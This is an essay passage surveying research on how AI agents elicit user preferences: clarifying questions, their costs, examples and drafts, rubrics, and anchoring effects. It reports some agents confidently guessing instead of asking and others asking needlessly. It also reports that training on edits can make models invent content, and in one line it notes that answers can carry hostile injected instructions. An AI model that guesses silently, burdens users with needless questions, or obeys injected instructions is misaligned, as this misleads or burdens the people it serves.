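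Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found a larger effect in customer service. They had 451 people act as customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people and a higher share with most of the general-purpose simulated customers, up to 77.8%. A simulated customer would often start with a name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real one might give only a first name and ask for help with a return. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike as customers.

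Researchers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated customer, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer. Success also depended on how people wrote. The rate was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A benchmark with one simulated customer would miss this gap.

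Much of the evidence about asking comes from simulated users, including the high success rate of search agents that ask the user a question. These results show that an agent can use a clear answer from someone who has one, but they probably overstate how much asking would help with people who reply in three words or reject a result without explaining why. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then checking a smaller set of tasks with people, as Pranav M R and colleagues did with their trained assistant. Findings about whether an agent asks at all are more trustworthy, because the agent decides whether to ask its first question before the user has replied to anything.

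### Whether agents notice that they should ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 500 real bug reports, either complete or reduced to a vague summary. Without encouragement to ask questions, the agents almost never did, even when the summary left out most of what they needed. When the instructions required them to ask, they solved up to 74% more of the vaguely summarized problems than they had without asking.

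Vijayvargiya and colleagues then made asking optional and tested whether agents could tell vague reports from complete ones. Half were complete, so an agent that always asked, or never did, would be right 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, did best, with 74% right when told that it could ask if anything was unclear and 89% when told that asking was critical to success. Even then, it failed to ask questions for 18% of the vague reports. Qwen 3 Coder was about as good at programming but never asked under any instructions. With moderate encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions for 95% of the complete reports. The test was fairly easy, since a two-line summary looks very different from a full report with code and error messages. However, the study counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so it would have missed any that came later.

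In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models from late 2025 on longer tasks. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, then ran agents on the 285 resulting versions to see how much the gaps mattered. Agents always failed on some versions, sometimes succeeded on others, and filled the gap without trouble on the rest. A good agent would ask about the missing information in the first kind and proceed without asking in the last. The next table gives results for three of the five models on two of the benchmarks. An agent "solved" a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

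| Model | Tool use: runs with a question | Tool use: solved without and with asking | Code repair: runs with a question | Code repair: solved without and with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

GPT-5.2 asked the user a question in nearly every tool-use run, although agents could complete a fifth of those tasks without an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less often in tool use and gained as much, but in code repair it rarely asked and gained nothing. A developer who tested it only on tool use would therefore have been misled about how it handles code. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase like "the file" sometimes seemed to cause more trouble than deleting it, because agents confidently picked a file instead of asking, as they sometimes did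 when the detail was missing.

An agent may also notice missing information better if it isn't doing the task at the same time. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster had one agent look for missing information and another write the code. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of a set of incomplete coding problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could ask questions. According to the blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), the same model solved 54.8% with no questions and 70.4% with full instructions. The pair therefore closed nearly all of the gap between those last two scores, while the single agent closed less than half. Dividing the work may not be enough in general, since *CONTRA* lists this method among those that often miss necessary questions when the model itself decides whether to ask.

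These three studies all used models that are now old. Results for newer models in Ask2Decide suggest that the problem has changed more than it has gone away. GPT-6.1 Sol asks readily but has trouble choosing what to ask. GLM-5.3 Flash still hardly asks, although its instructions warned that its first plan would count.

### What questions cost

Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking. A question interrupts the user, the work may stop until the user replies, and too many questions make the user lose confidence in the agent. In the email case, if the harm of an interruption is 3 on the same scale as the other values, the agent should archive the messages without asking, because the answer is worth only 2.4. If there is no archive, the answer is worth 6, so the agent should ask.

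Agents can, to some extent, ask fewer questions when the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer questions, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Answers raised the share of each task it completed by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive, so it kept about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half as many questions. But the model relied on instructions about how freely it could interrupt, which people rarely include in a request.

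When nobody is watching an agent work, the main drawback of asking questions is delay. A question that comes up at one in the morning may go unanswered until eight. Asking at the start avoids the wait and leaves less work to redo, but an agent that hasn't looked around yet will ask things it could have found out alone. In the Ambig-SWE experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 read the code before asking anything, and it learned nearly as much from an average of 4.0 questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from 6.0. DeepSeek-v2 asked straight away, often about technical details that the person reporting a fault probably wouldn't know. A household robot could compromise by looking over the shelves for a minute, then asking its questions before the owner leaves.

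When users lose trust, later questions can become less useful. An owner who has just told the robot what colour the walls are may answer the next question without reading it, even if that question is about the manuscript. If careless answers become common enough, even a well-chosen question is worth nothing, as in the email calculation. None of these studies followed users long enough to measure this effect.

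The number of questions an assistant asks is a poor measure of the burden on the user. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in agents' questions, and the most common fault was packing several questions into one. Yet people who worked with the assistant trained by Pranav M R and colleagues answered longer questions and finished sooner. A long question about one subject may be easier to answer than several short ones that arrive ten minutes apart.

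Asking also creates a security risk, because an answer can contain hostile instructions if someone other than the user can write or alter it.

### Standards that people cannot put into words

In all these experiments, whoever answered the questions had the missing information in front of them. The participants had a photograph, the operators had notes, and the simulated users had the full instructions. An owner who wants their study tidied may have nothing like that to consult.

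Suppose the robot asks Marta how many loose papers make a desk messy. She has never counted, but she has to give a number, so she says "about ten". If she would have said the same whether her real limit was six or twenty, the robot learns nothing about her standard from the answer. In the formula, what the agent expects after each answer is the same as what it expected before, so the value of asking is zero. Asking can even do harm if the robot acts on the number and leaves nine letters spread across a desk she can't bear to look at.

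More specific questions help with some of this. Marta may not know her limit for papers, but when the robot asks, she may realise that she doesn't mind them in a stack. Such questions work when she can put what she knows into words, but less well for how cramped a room may feel, how many piles of paper are as bad as one dirty plate, or how hard the robot may grip an old photograph. She could discuss the desk with the robot for hours without giving it a rule she would stand by the next day. But if it cleared half the desk and asked whether that was enough, she could probably tell at a glance.

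## Showing examples, drafts and proposed criteria

Showing users an example or a draft helps because people usually find it easier to notice a broken rule than to state one. Faltings and colleagues give the example of a traveller who dislikes a certain airport but doesn't think to mention it until the booking system proposes a flight with a connection there. A question about airports might have got the same answer, but the designers would have had to guess that airports mattered, and add similar questions about seats, meals and luggage. A proposed flight lets the traveller check all of these at once.

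The system can choose what to show in several ways, but the user always reacts to something it picked, so the choice may also influence what the user says.

### Borderline cases

A system learns little from examples picked at random, because most of them are easy to judge. If Marta looks at 100 photographs of rooms and 95 are plainly tidy or plainly filthy, only her judgments of the other five help the system learn how tidy a room must be to satisfy her.

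*Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool, built at Google, that looks for the harder examples. It lets someone without technical training teach a computer to recognise a subjective category of picture, such as "gourmet tuna". The user types phrases for what belongs (seared tuna, tuna sushi) and what doesn't (canned tuna), then marks each of 100 pictures found with those phrases as in or out. The tool uses these to train a *classifier*, a program that sorts pictures into the two groups. It then runs the classifier over millions of other pictures, gives the user 100 that the classifier sorts with low confidence to mark, and trains it again. Five such rounds took 24 minutes on average.

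Fourteen volunteers each taught the tool a different concept. On the seven concepts that were hardest for an untrained model, 600 labels from the volunteer produced better classifiers than 3,000 labels from hired workers. The workers had the volunteer's written instructions, which described the concept and the difficult cases. Careless work may explain some of the gap, but the gap also suggests that the instructions left out part of what guided the volunteers' own labels.

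Agile Modeling works best for people who already know what they mean. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, found that professional content moderators often don't. The moderators started with a rough idea and refined it by looking for awkward cases. For "beautiful images", one such case was an industrial site that had become a park. They also said that these cases were slow and frustrating to find. Agile Deliberation finds them for the user, in two stages. For "healthy food", it works like this:

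1. *Scoping.* A language model divides the concept into narrower categories, such as fresh fruit, smoothies, fried fast food and people shopping for groceries, and shows sample pictures of each. The user counts each category as healthy food, excludes it, or drops it as unhelpful. This gives a first written definition, which a model that can interpret pictures uses as its instructions for classifying them.
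2. *Iteration.* The system shows a small batch of pictures that all raise the same doubt about the definition, such as salads with creamy dressing. The user labels each one and explains any disagreement with the classifier, for example that this salad has too much cream but a light drizzle would be fine. A language model then drafts several new definitions, and the system keeps the one that best reproduces all the user's labels so far. The user can edit it before the next batch.

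Agile Modeling picks pictures that the classifier is unsure about, but a classifier can be confident about cases that people find doubtful and unsure about cases they find clear. Agile Deliberation instead uses a language model to find what the written definition leaves open. Each batch of pictures raises only one doubt, so the user can settle it and move on. A camera system could similarly show a batch of clips in which food ends up on the floor.

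Wang and colleagues tested the system with nine people who had no professional moderation experience. The two concepts were healthy food and "paid to play", which covers clickbait pictures promising unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Each person worked on one concept with Agile Deliberation and on the other by hand, using an image search engine and rewriting the definition themselves. There were 18 sessions, each about 90 minutes long. After each session, the participant labelled 200 new pictures, and Wang and colleagues compared these labels with the classifier's.

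They measured the match with F1, a score that combines precision (the share of the classifier's picks that are right) and recall (the share of the right pictures that it finds), with the participant's labels as the answer key:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a third of the pictures were healthy and a classifier accepted every picture, its recall would be 1, its precision 1/3 and its F1 0.5.

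| Concept and method | F1 of the untuned classifier | F1 after the session | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.59 | +11 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.51 | +8 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.58 | +10 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.79 | −3 |

The healthy food results are weaker evidence for Agile Deliberation than they look, because the two groups differed in how much they agreed with the classifier before any tuning. The classifier was the same for both, but one group agreed with about a third of its "healthy" labels and the other with nearly three quarters. The second group's idea of healthy food was already close to the classifier's labels, so no method could have helped them much. Wang and colleagues compare improvements rather than final scores because the starting points differed, but that doesn't correct for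 the second group having less room to improve.

For "paid to play", the groups started closer together, and Agile Deliberation led by only three points, with four or five people per group on average. The lead disappeared when Wang and colleagues gave the finished definitions to two other models. Definitions written by hand raised those models' F1 by 15 and 12 points, while Agile Deliberation's raised it by 6 and 10. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the system produces better definitions than a patient person can write with a search engine.

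The study gives better evidence that the system makes the work easier. All nine participants preferred using the system and rated the effort significantly lower with it. When working by hand, they made an average of 7.3 searches and tended to keep exploring the same kind of doubt. For example, one repeatedly searched for healthy food served with fried food. Another said, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions."

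### Comparing rooms in threes

In Agile Deliberation, a language model proposes the categories. They can also come from the person, as in the *repertory grid*, a method the psychologist George Kelly devised in the 1950s. Kelly asked patients to think of three people they knew and say how two of them were alike and different from the third. Each answer gave a *construct*, a scale with a description in the patient's own words at each end.

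The robot could do this by showing Marta three photographs: a desk with eight piles of paper, a table with two dirty plates, and a hallway with coats and shoes on the floor. It would then ask which two are alike in a way that the third isn't.

Marta pairs the papers with the coats, because both can be left where they are, while the plates will start to smell. Asked for another pairing, she puts the plates with the coats, because someone has walked away from both, while the papers are still in use. Finally, she pairs the papers with the plates, because only the coats are in people's way. The robot now has three constructs and asks her to rate each photograph from 1 to 5 on each one, and then on how messy it looks overall.

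| Construct | Papers | Plates | Coats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will keep (1) to will smell (5) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Still in use (1) to abandoned (5) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Out of the way (1) to in the way (5) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Tidy (1) to messy (5) | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The robot can find the construct closest to Marta's overall judgement by adding up the differences between each row and the last one. The total is 4 for smell (1 + 0 + 3), 3 for abandonment (1 + 1 + 1) and 6 for being in the way (1 + 4 + 1). Abandonment is closest, which suggests that Marta minds things that nobody is coming back to. She had never said this, and "five points per plate" doesn't express it. If this interpretation is right, a plate beside a half-finished meal shouldn't bother her, but a stack of paper untouched since spring should.

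With only three photographs, totals of 3 and 4 are too close for the robot to choose between abandonment and smell. It would need perhaps ten photographs, and should then test its guess on new ones, such as one of the half-finished meal.

The method also has limits that more ratings won't remove. It can only reveal differences that appear in the photographs, so Marta won't mention noise or a missing receipt. If the robot keeps asking for differences, she will eventually offer one she doesn't care about, such as the colour of the carpet. The overall rating helps identify such differences, because across enough photographs a construct that has nothing to do with mess shouldn't correlate with it.

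### Prompts for what is missing

Some criteria can't be shown in a picture, and people forget many criteria when they write a list. Bond, Carlson and Keeney had earlier found that people leave out about half of their objectives, and in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010) they tested ways to help. They first asked students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster for their room. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49% said they had thought too narrowly and 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough.

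In one experiment, 158 business students listed their objectives for choosing a business school. One group had only blank lines to fill in. A second group also saw four sample objectives, all about the school's quality or standing, such as its ranking. A third group wrote under headings such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs". As in the earlier studies, a master list then showed what the students had left out.

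Students given blank lines wrote 9.2 objectives on average, and those given headings wrote 12.7. Those given samples had 12.2, including the four samples. Bond and colleagues corrected for the samples and got about 10.5, which was not significantly more than with blank lines. The students given samples also found more objectives on the master list that they had missed, 10.8 compared with 7.9 in each of the other groups. Bond and colleagues suggest that the samples may have fixed these students' attention on similar objectives. Students given headings wrote more than those given blank lines but missed just as many, so the headings seem to have helped them be more specific rather than more complete.

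In another experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for a summer internship and then had a chance to add more. For this second attempt, most of them read a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their important objectives at first and can usually find more without much effort.

| Second request | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| "Please review your list", no warning | 0.55 | 20% |
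| Warning | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, with headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning accounted for most of the improvement, and adding headings to it brought no significant further gain. An assistant that finishes by asking "Anything else?" is using something close to the least effective version, shown in the first row. It would probably do better to tell users that most people forget about half of what matters to them, and then ask for three more things.

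The students rated the objectives they added about as highly as their original ones (7.23 and 7.28 out of 9), which suggests that they didn't invent objectives just because they had to find nine more.

Bond and colleagues recommend that people list their criteria alone, then try to roughly double the list before looking at someone else's. This process would be excessive for tidying a desk but reasonable before a robot packs up a house.

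### Drafts and corrections

A system can also produce something and let the user object to it. In *example critiquing*, it shows a few complete options, the user says what is wrong with them, and the system updates its model of the user's preferences and shows new ones. Faltings and colleagues illustrate how such a model works with someone looking for a flat near Lausanne. This person is willing to pay 700, wants an area of at least 30, and prefers the centre to two suburbs, Morges and Renens. The system scores each flat as

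(700 − price) + 20 × (area − 30) + 100 × location,

where location is 2 for the centre, 1 for Morges and 0 for Renens. A flat in the centre with a price of 800 and an area of 25 scores −100 − 100 + 200 = 0. A flat in Renens with the same price and an area of 35 scores −100 + 100 + 0 = 0. They tie for first place, and neither is attractive.

The person then notices that the flat in Renens is two minutes from a bus stop and decides that this matters. The system adds 100 points for any flat within three minutes of a bus stop, which puts the Renens flat first. The system didn't have to ask about buses. Because each preference is a separate term in the score, the person can add or withdraw one without answering the earlier questions again.

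This works only if the options include something to react to. If every flat on the screen had been far from a bus stop, the person might never have thought about that distance. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, therefore add options chosen for preferences the user may have but hasn't stated. In tests with real and simulated users, these suggestions prompted people to state more preferences and improved their chance of finding the option they liked best by up to 78%.

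Critiquing also avoids asking people to put numbers on their preferences. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues point out in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (2012) that people can easily say they prefer more holiday to less, but not that they like 30 days 2.5 times as much as 28.

Users often edit a written draft themselves instead of critiquing it. Such an edit shows exactly what they wanted to change but not why. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 medical consultations for which an AI system had drafted notes. They estimate that over 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contained at least one change that nothing in the system's input supported. For example, a doctor might have added a test result that the system had never seen. That edit would be correct, but a model trained to imitate it may learn to invent test results.

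Real edits to medical notes are not public, so Jeong and colleagues tested this with partly simulated ones. Training on all the edits made the model's drafts more like the clinicians' but added unsupported content. Filtering out the unsupported edits and those that reflected personal preference largely avoided this problem and kept much of the improvement.

They removed personal edits, such as changing prose to bullet points, because they wanted a model that would suit clinicians in general. A system that works for one person should keep those edits, since they show that person's standard, but it would still have to ignore unsupported edits. If Marta takes an envelope back out of the recycling because the council has just phoned about it, the robot shouldn't conclude that she wants to keep every envelope.

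A system can learn from an edit by treating the edited version as a model answer, by treating it as the version the user preferred to the draft, or by applying a penalty that grows with the amount of change. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) finds that none of these methods is always best and that a combination worked best in the two areas it tested.

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROSE, a method that learns from texts users write themselves instead of from their edits to a draft. A language model describes the user's style, tries to write the same text from that description, compares the result with what the user wrote, and revises the description. It repeats this until the texts match, the description stops changing or it reaches a set limit. PROSE then splits the description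 into parts and drops any that the user's other texts don't support, such as "adds jokes" when only one email contains a joke. PROSE did 33% better than an earlier method that learns from edits, but a language model with a fixed list of preferences simulated the users, and real writers are less consistent.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues object to learning from edits for two reasons. First, when a user leaves a draft alone, the system can't tell whether the draft met all of the user's preferences or just enough of them to be acceptable. Second, the draft influences what the user ends up writing. Asking people to write everything themselves would defeat the purpose of an assistant, but most people have old emails, written without one, that a system could learn from.

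If a system could predict corrections, the user wouldn't have to make them. In *Edit Recommendation*, Kikuta (2026) used real chat logs to test whether a language model could predict the changes users request, and found that some are inherently hard to predict. Using a second model to filter out suggestions unlikely to be right raised the success rate of those shown by 12 to 25 percentage points. An assistant could therefore suggest likely changes and otherwise wait for the user to respond.

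Drafts are less useful for constraints on how the system reaches a result. A clean desk looks the same whether the receipts are in a drawer or in the bin. To find out in time whether to keep the receipts, the robot would have to show the owner what it was about to throw away.

### Criteria and plans for approval

Some software developers already work this way. In spec-driven development, a coding agent and its user agree on a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before the agent writes any code. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a version in which the user must approve each document before the next stage starts. It examines nine pieces of work done this way, five of which produced books or research documents rather than software. It notes that most of the evidence on spec-driven development comes from companies that sell tools for it.

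A plan can reveal a questionable interpretation before the agent acts on it. The web research agents that chose different measures of growth could each have stated their measure in one line and let the user correct it.

Other systems propose criteria that they or the user will use to judge the results. *iRULER* (2026) helps people write a *rubric*, a table that lists criteria and describes each level of quality. The user names a criterion and sets its weight, and a language model can suggest the descriptions, since many people struggle to say how one level differs from the next. The system then grades the rubric. This can improve a criterion's wording, but it can't show whether the user cares about that criterion.

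Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also try to find criteria that the model has missed. In *CritLens*, a language model reads product reviews and proposes criteria, and the system then highlights the reviews that none of the criteria cover. Someone buying printers might read in one of these reviews that a driver stopped working after an update, and realise that compatibility is essential. In the case studies, the model's first set of criteria covered less than 60% of the review material. A procurement manager told Wu and colleagues that ChatGPT's reports on such reviews mentioned reasonable prices and good quality but left out "the details I truly care about".

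People seem to approve proposed criteria readily. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) tested Attune, a system that derives scoring criteria from a set of texts such as student essays. Participants checked the criteria against individual texts, overwhelmingly agreed with them and seldom deleted any. Those they deleted were mostly too specific or overlapped with others. The criteria may have been good, but people accept most sensible objectives when they read them, so their approval is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

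People can judge a criterion more easily when they see the ratings it produces. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) reports observations of a team that showed teaching experts a chatbot's answers and a language model's ratings of those answers. The experts made the criteria more descriptive as they reviewed them.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a study of a large undergraduate course, shows how such a comparison can reveal a requirement missing from a rubric. A rubric might require students to understand "substitutes in consumption". When a student wrote only that two goods were "substitutes", the AI often accepted the answer, but instructors would not. The instructors had always had a stricter standard but hadn't noticed that the rubric didn't include it.

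When people disagree with the system, they don't always correct the criterion. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) watched 15 people refine criteria while a language model applied them. Some made a criterion more specific or more general, but others changed their own judgements.

### When examples shape the answer

The main objection to all of these methods is that someone who changes a judgement after seeing the system's verdict may have spotted a mistake or may just have deferred to the system. If users come to want whatever the system shows them, its record of their criteria partly reflects its own suggestions.

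Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly suggestions influence people. They hired 410 people online, most of whom labelled the themes in excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, these majorities chose 40% of the labels it had suggested. When other groups could see the suggestions, the figure rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The number of excerpts labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19 out of 200.

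GPT-4's suggestions made people more confident but no faster. They also made the model look better, since its average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A household robot could similarly overestimate its success if it measured that success by how often its owner approved its proposals.

These people were labelling strangers' conversations with someone else's list of themes, so they had little reason to resist a plausible suggestion. Marta knows her own study, and a photograph won't change her dislike of dirty plates. But she may have no opinion about the order of her books, which would make her more like the hired workers. Some of the suggestions may also have been good ones that people had overlooked, and the experiment can't distinguish reminding people from steering them.

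The alternatives aren't neutral either. People who list their objectives without prompts forget half of them, and a question about departure times can create a preference that the traveller never had. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should both elicit users' preferences and help users construct them. On that view, some influence is part of the help, but the system still has to make sure that one example doesn't determine the user's preferences.

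The easiest safeguard is to ask users what they want before showing them anything. Bond and colleagues' advice to write a list alone first has the same effect. Even one sentence from Marta about what bothers her would give the robot something to compare with her later answers.

The system can also vary its examples. The robot could show Marta her books arranged by colour, by subject and by size, changing which comes first, instead of showing her only the colour arrangement and asking whether she approves. If she chooses "by subject" whatever the order, the preference is probably her own. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend varied contexts to keep people from writing criteria that are too specific, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that offering alternatives might reduce the influence of a single set of suggestions. Marta may still want an arrangement that the system didn't generate, so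 the robot should also let her reject all three.

Asking Marta again a week later with different photographs tests whether she adopted a criterion only because of one striking picture. The robot should compare averages over several rooms.

Finally, the system can set some cases aside to test its criteria. Suppose Marta sorts 20 photographs into "tidy enough" and "not tidy enough" before the robot shows her any proposals, and the robot doesn't learn from her answers. After the session, the robot applies its new criteria to the same photographs. If it matches 17 of her 20 judgements, the rate of agreement is 85%, but with so few photographs the true rate could plausibly be from 62% to 97%.

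Marta can also sort the photographs again after the session, without seeing how the robot sorted them. If the robot matches 12 of her original judgements but 18 of her new ones, she has moved towards its criteria. She may have learned something about what she wants or just got used to the robot's choices. The robot could show her the photographs on which she changed her mind and ask which judgement she stands by. That would be worth doing for a camera system that a family will use for years. For one afternoon's tidying, it is probably enough for Marta to give a one-sentence instruction and check the desk when it is half tidied.
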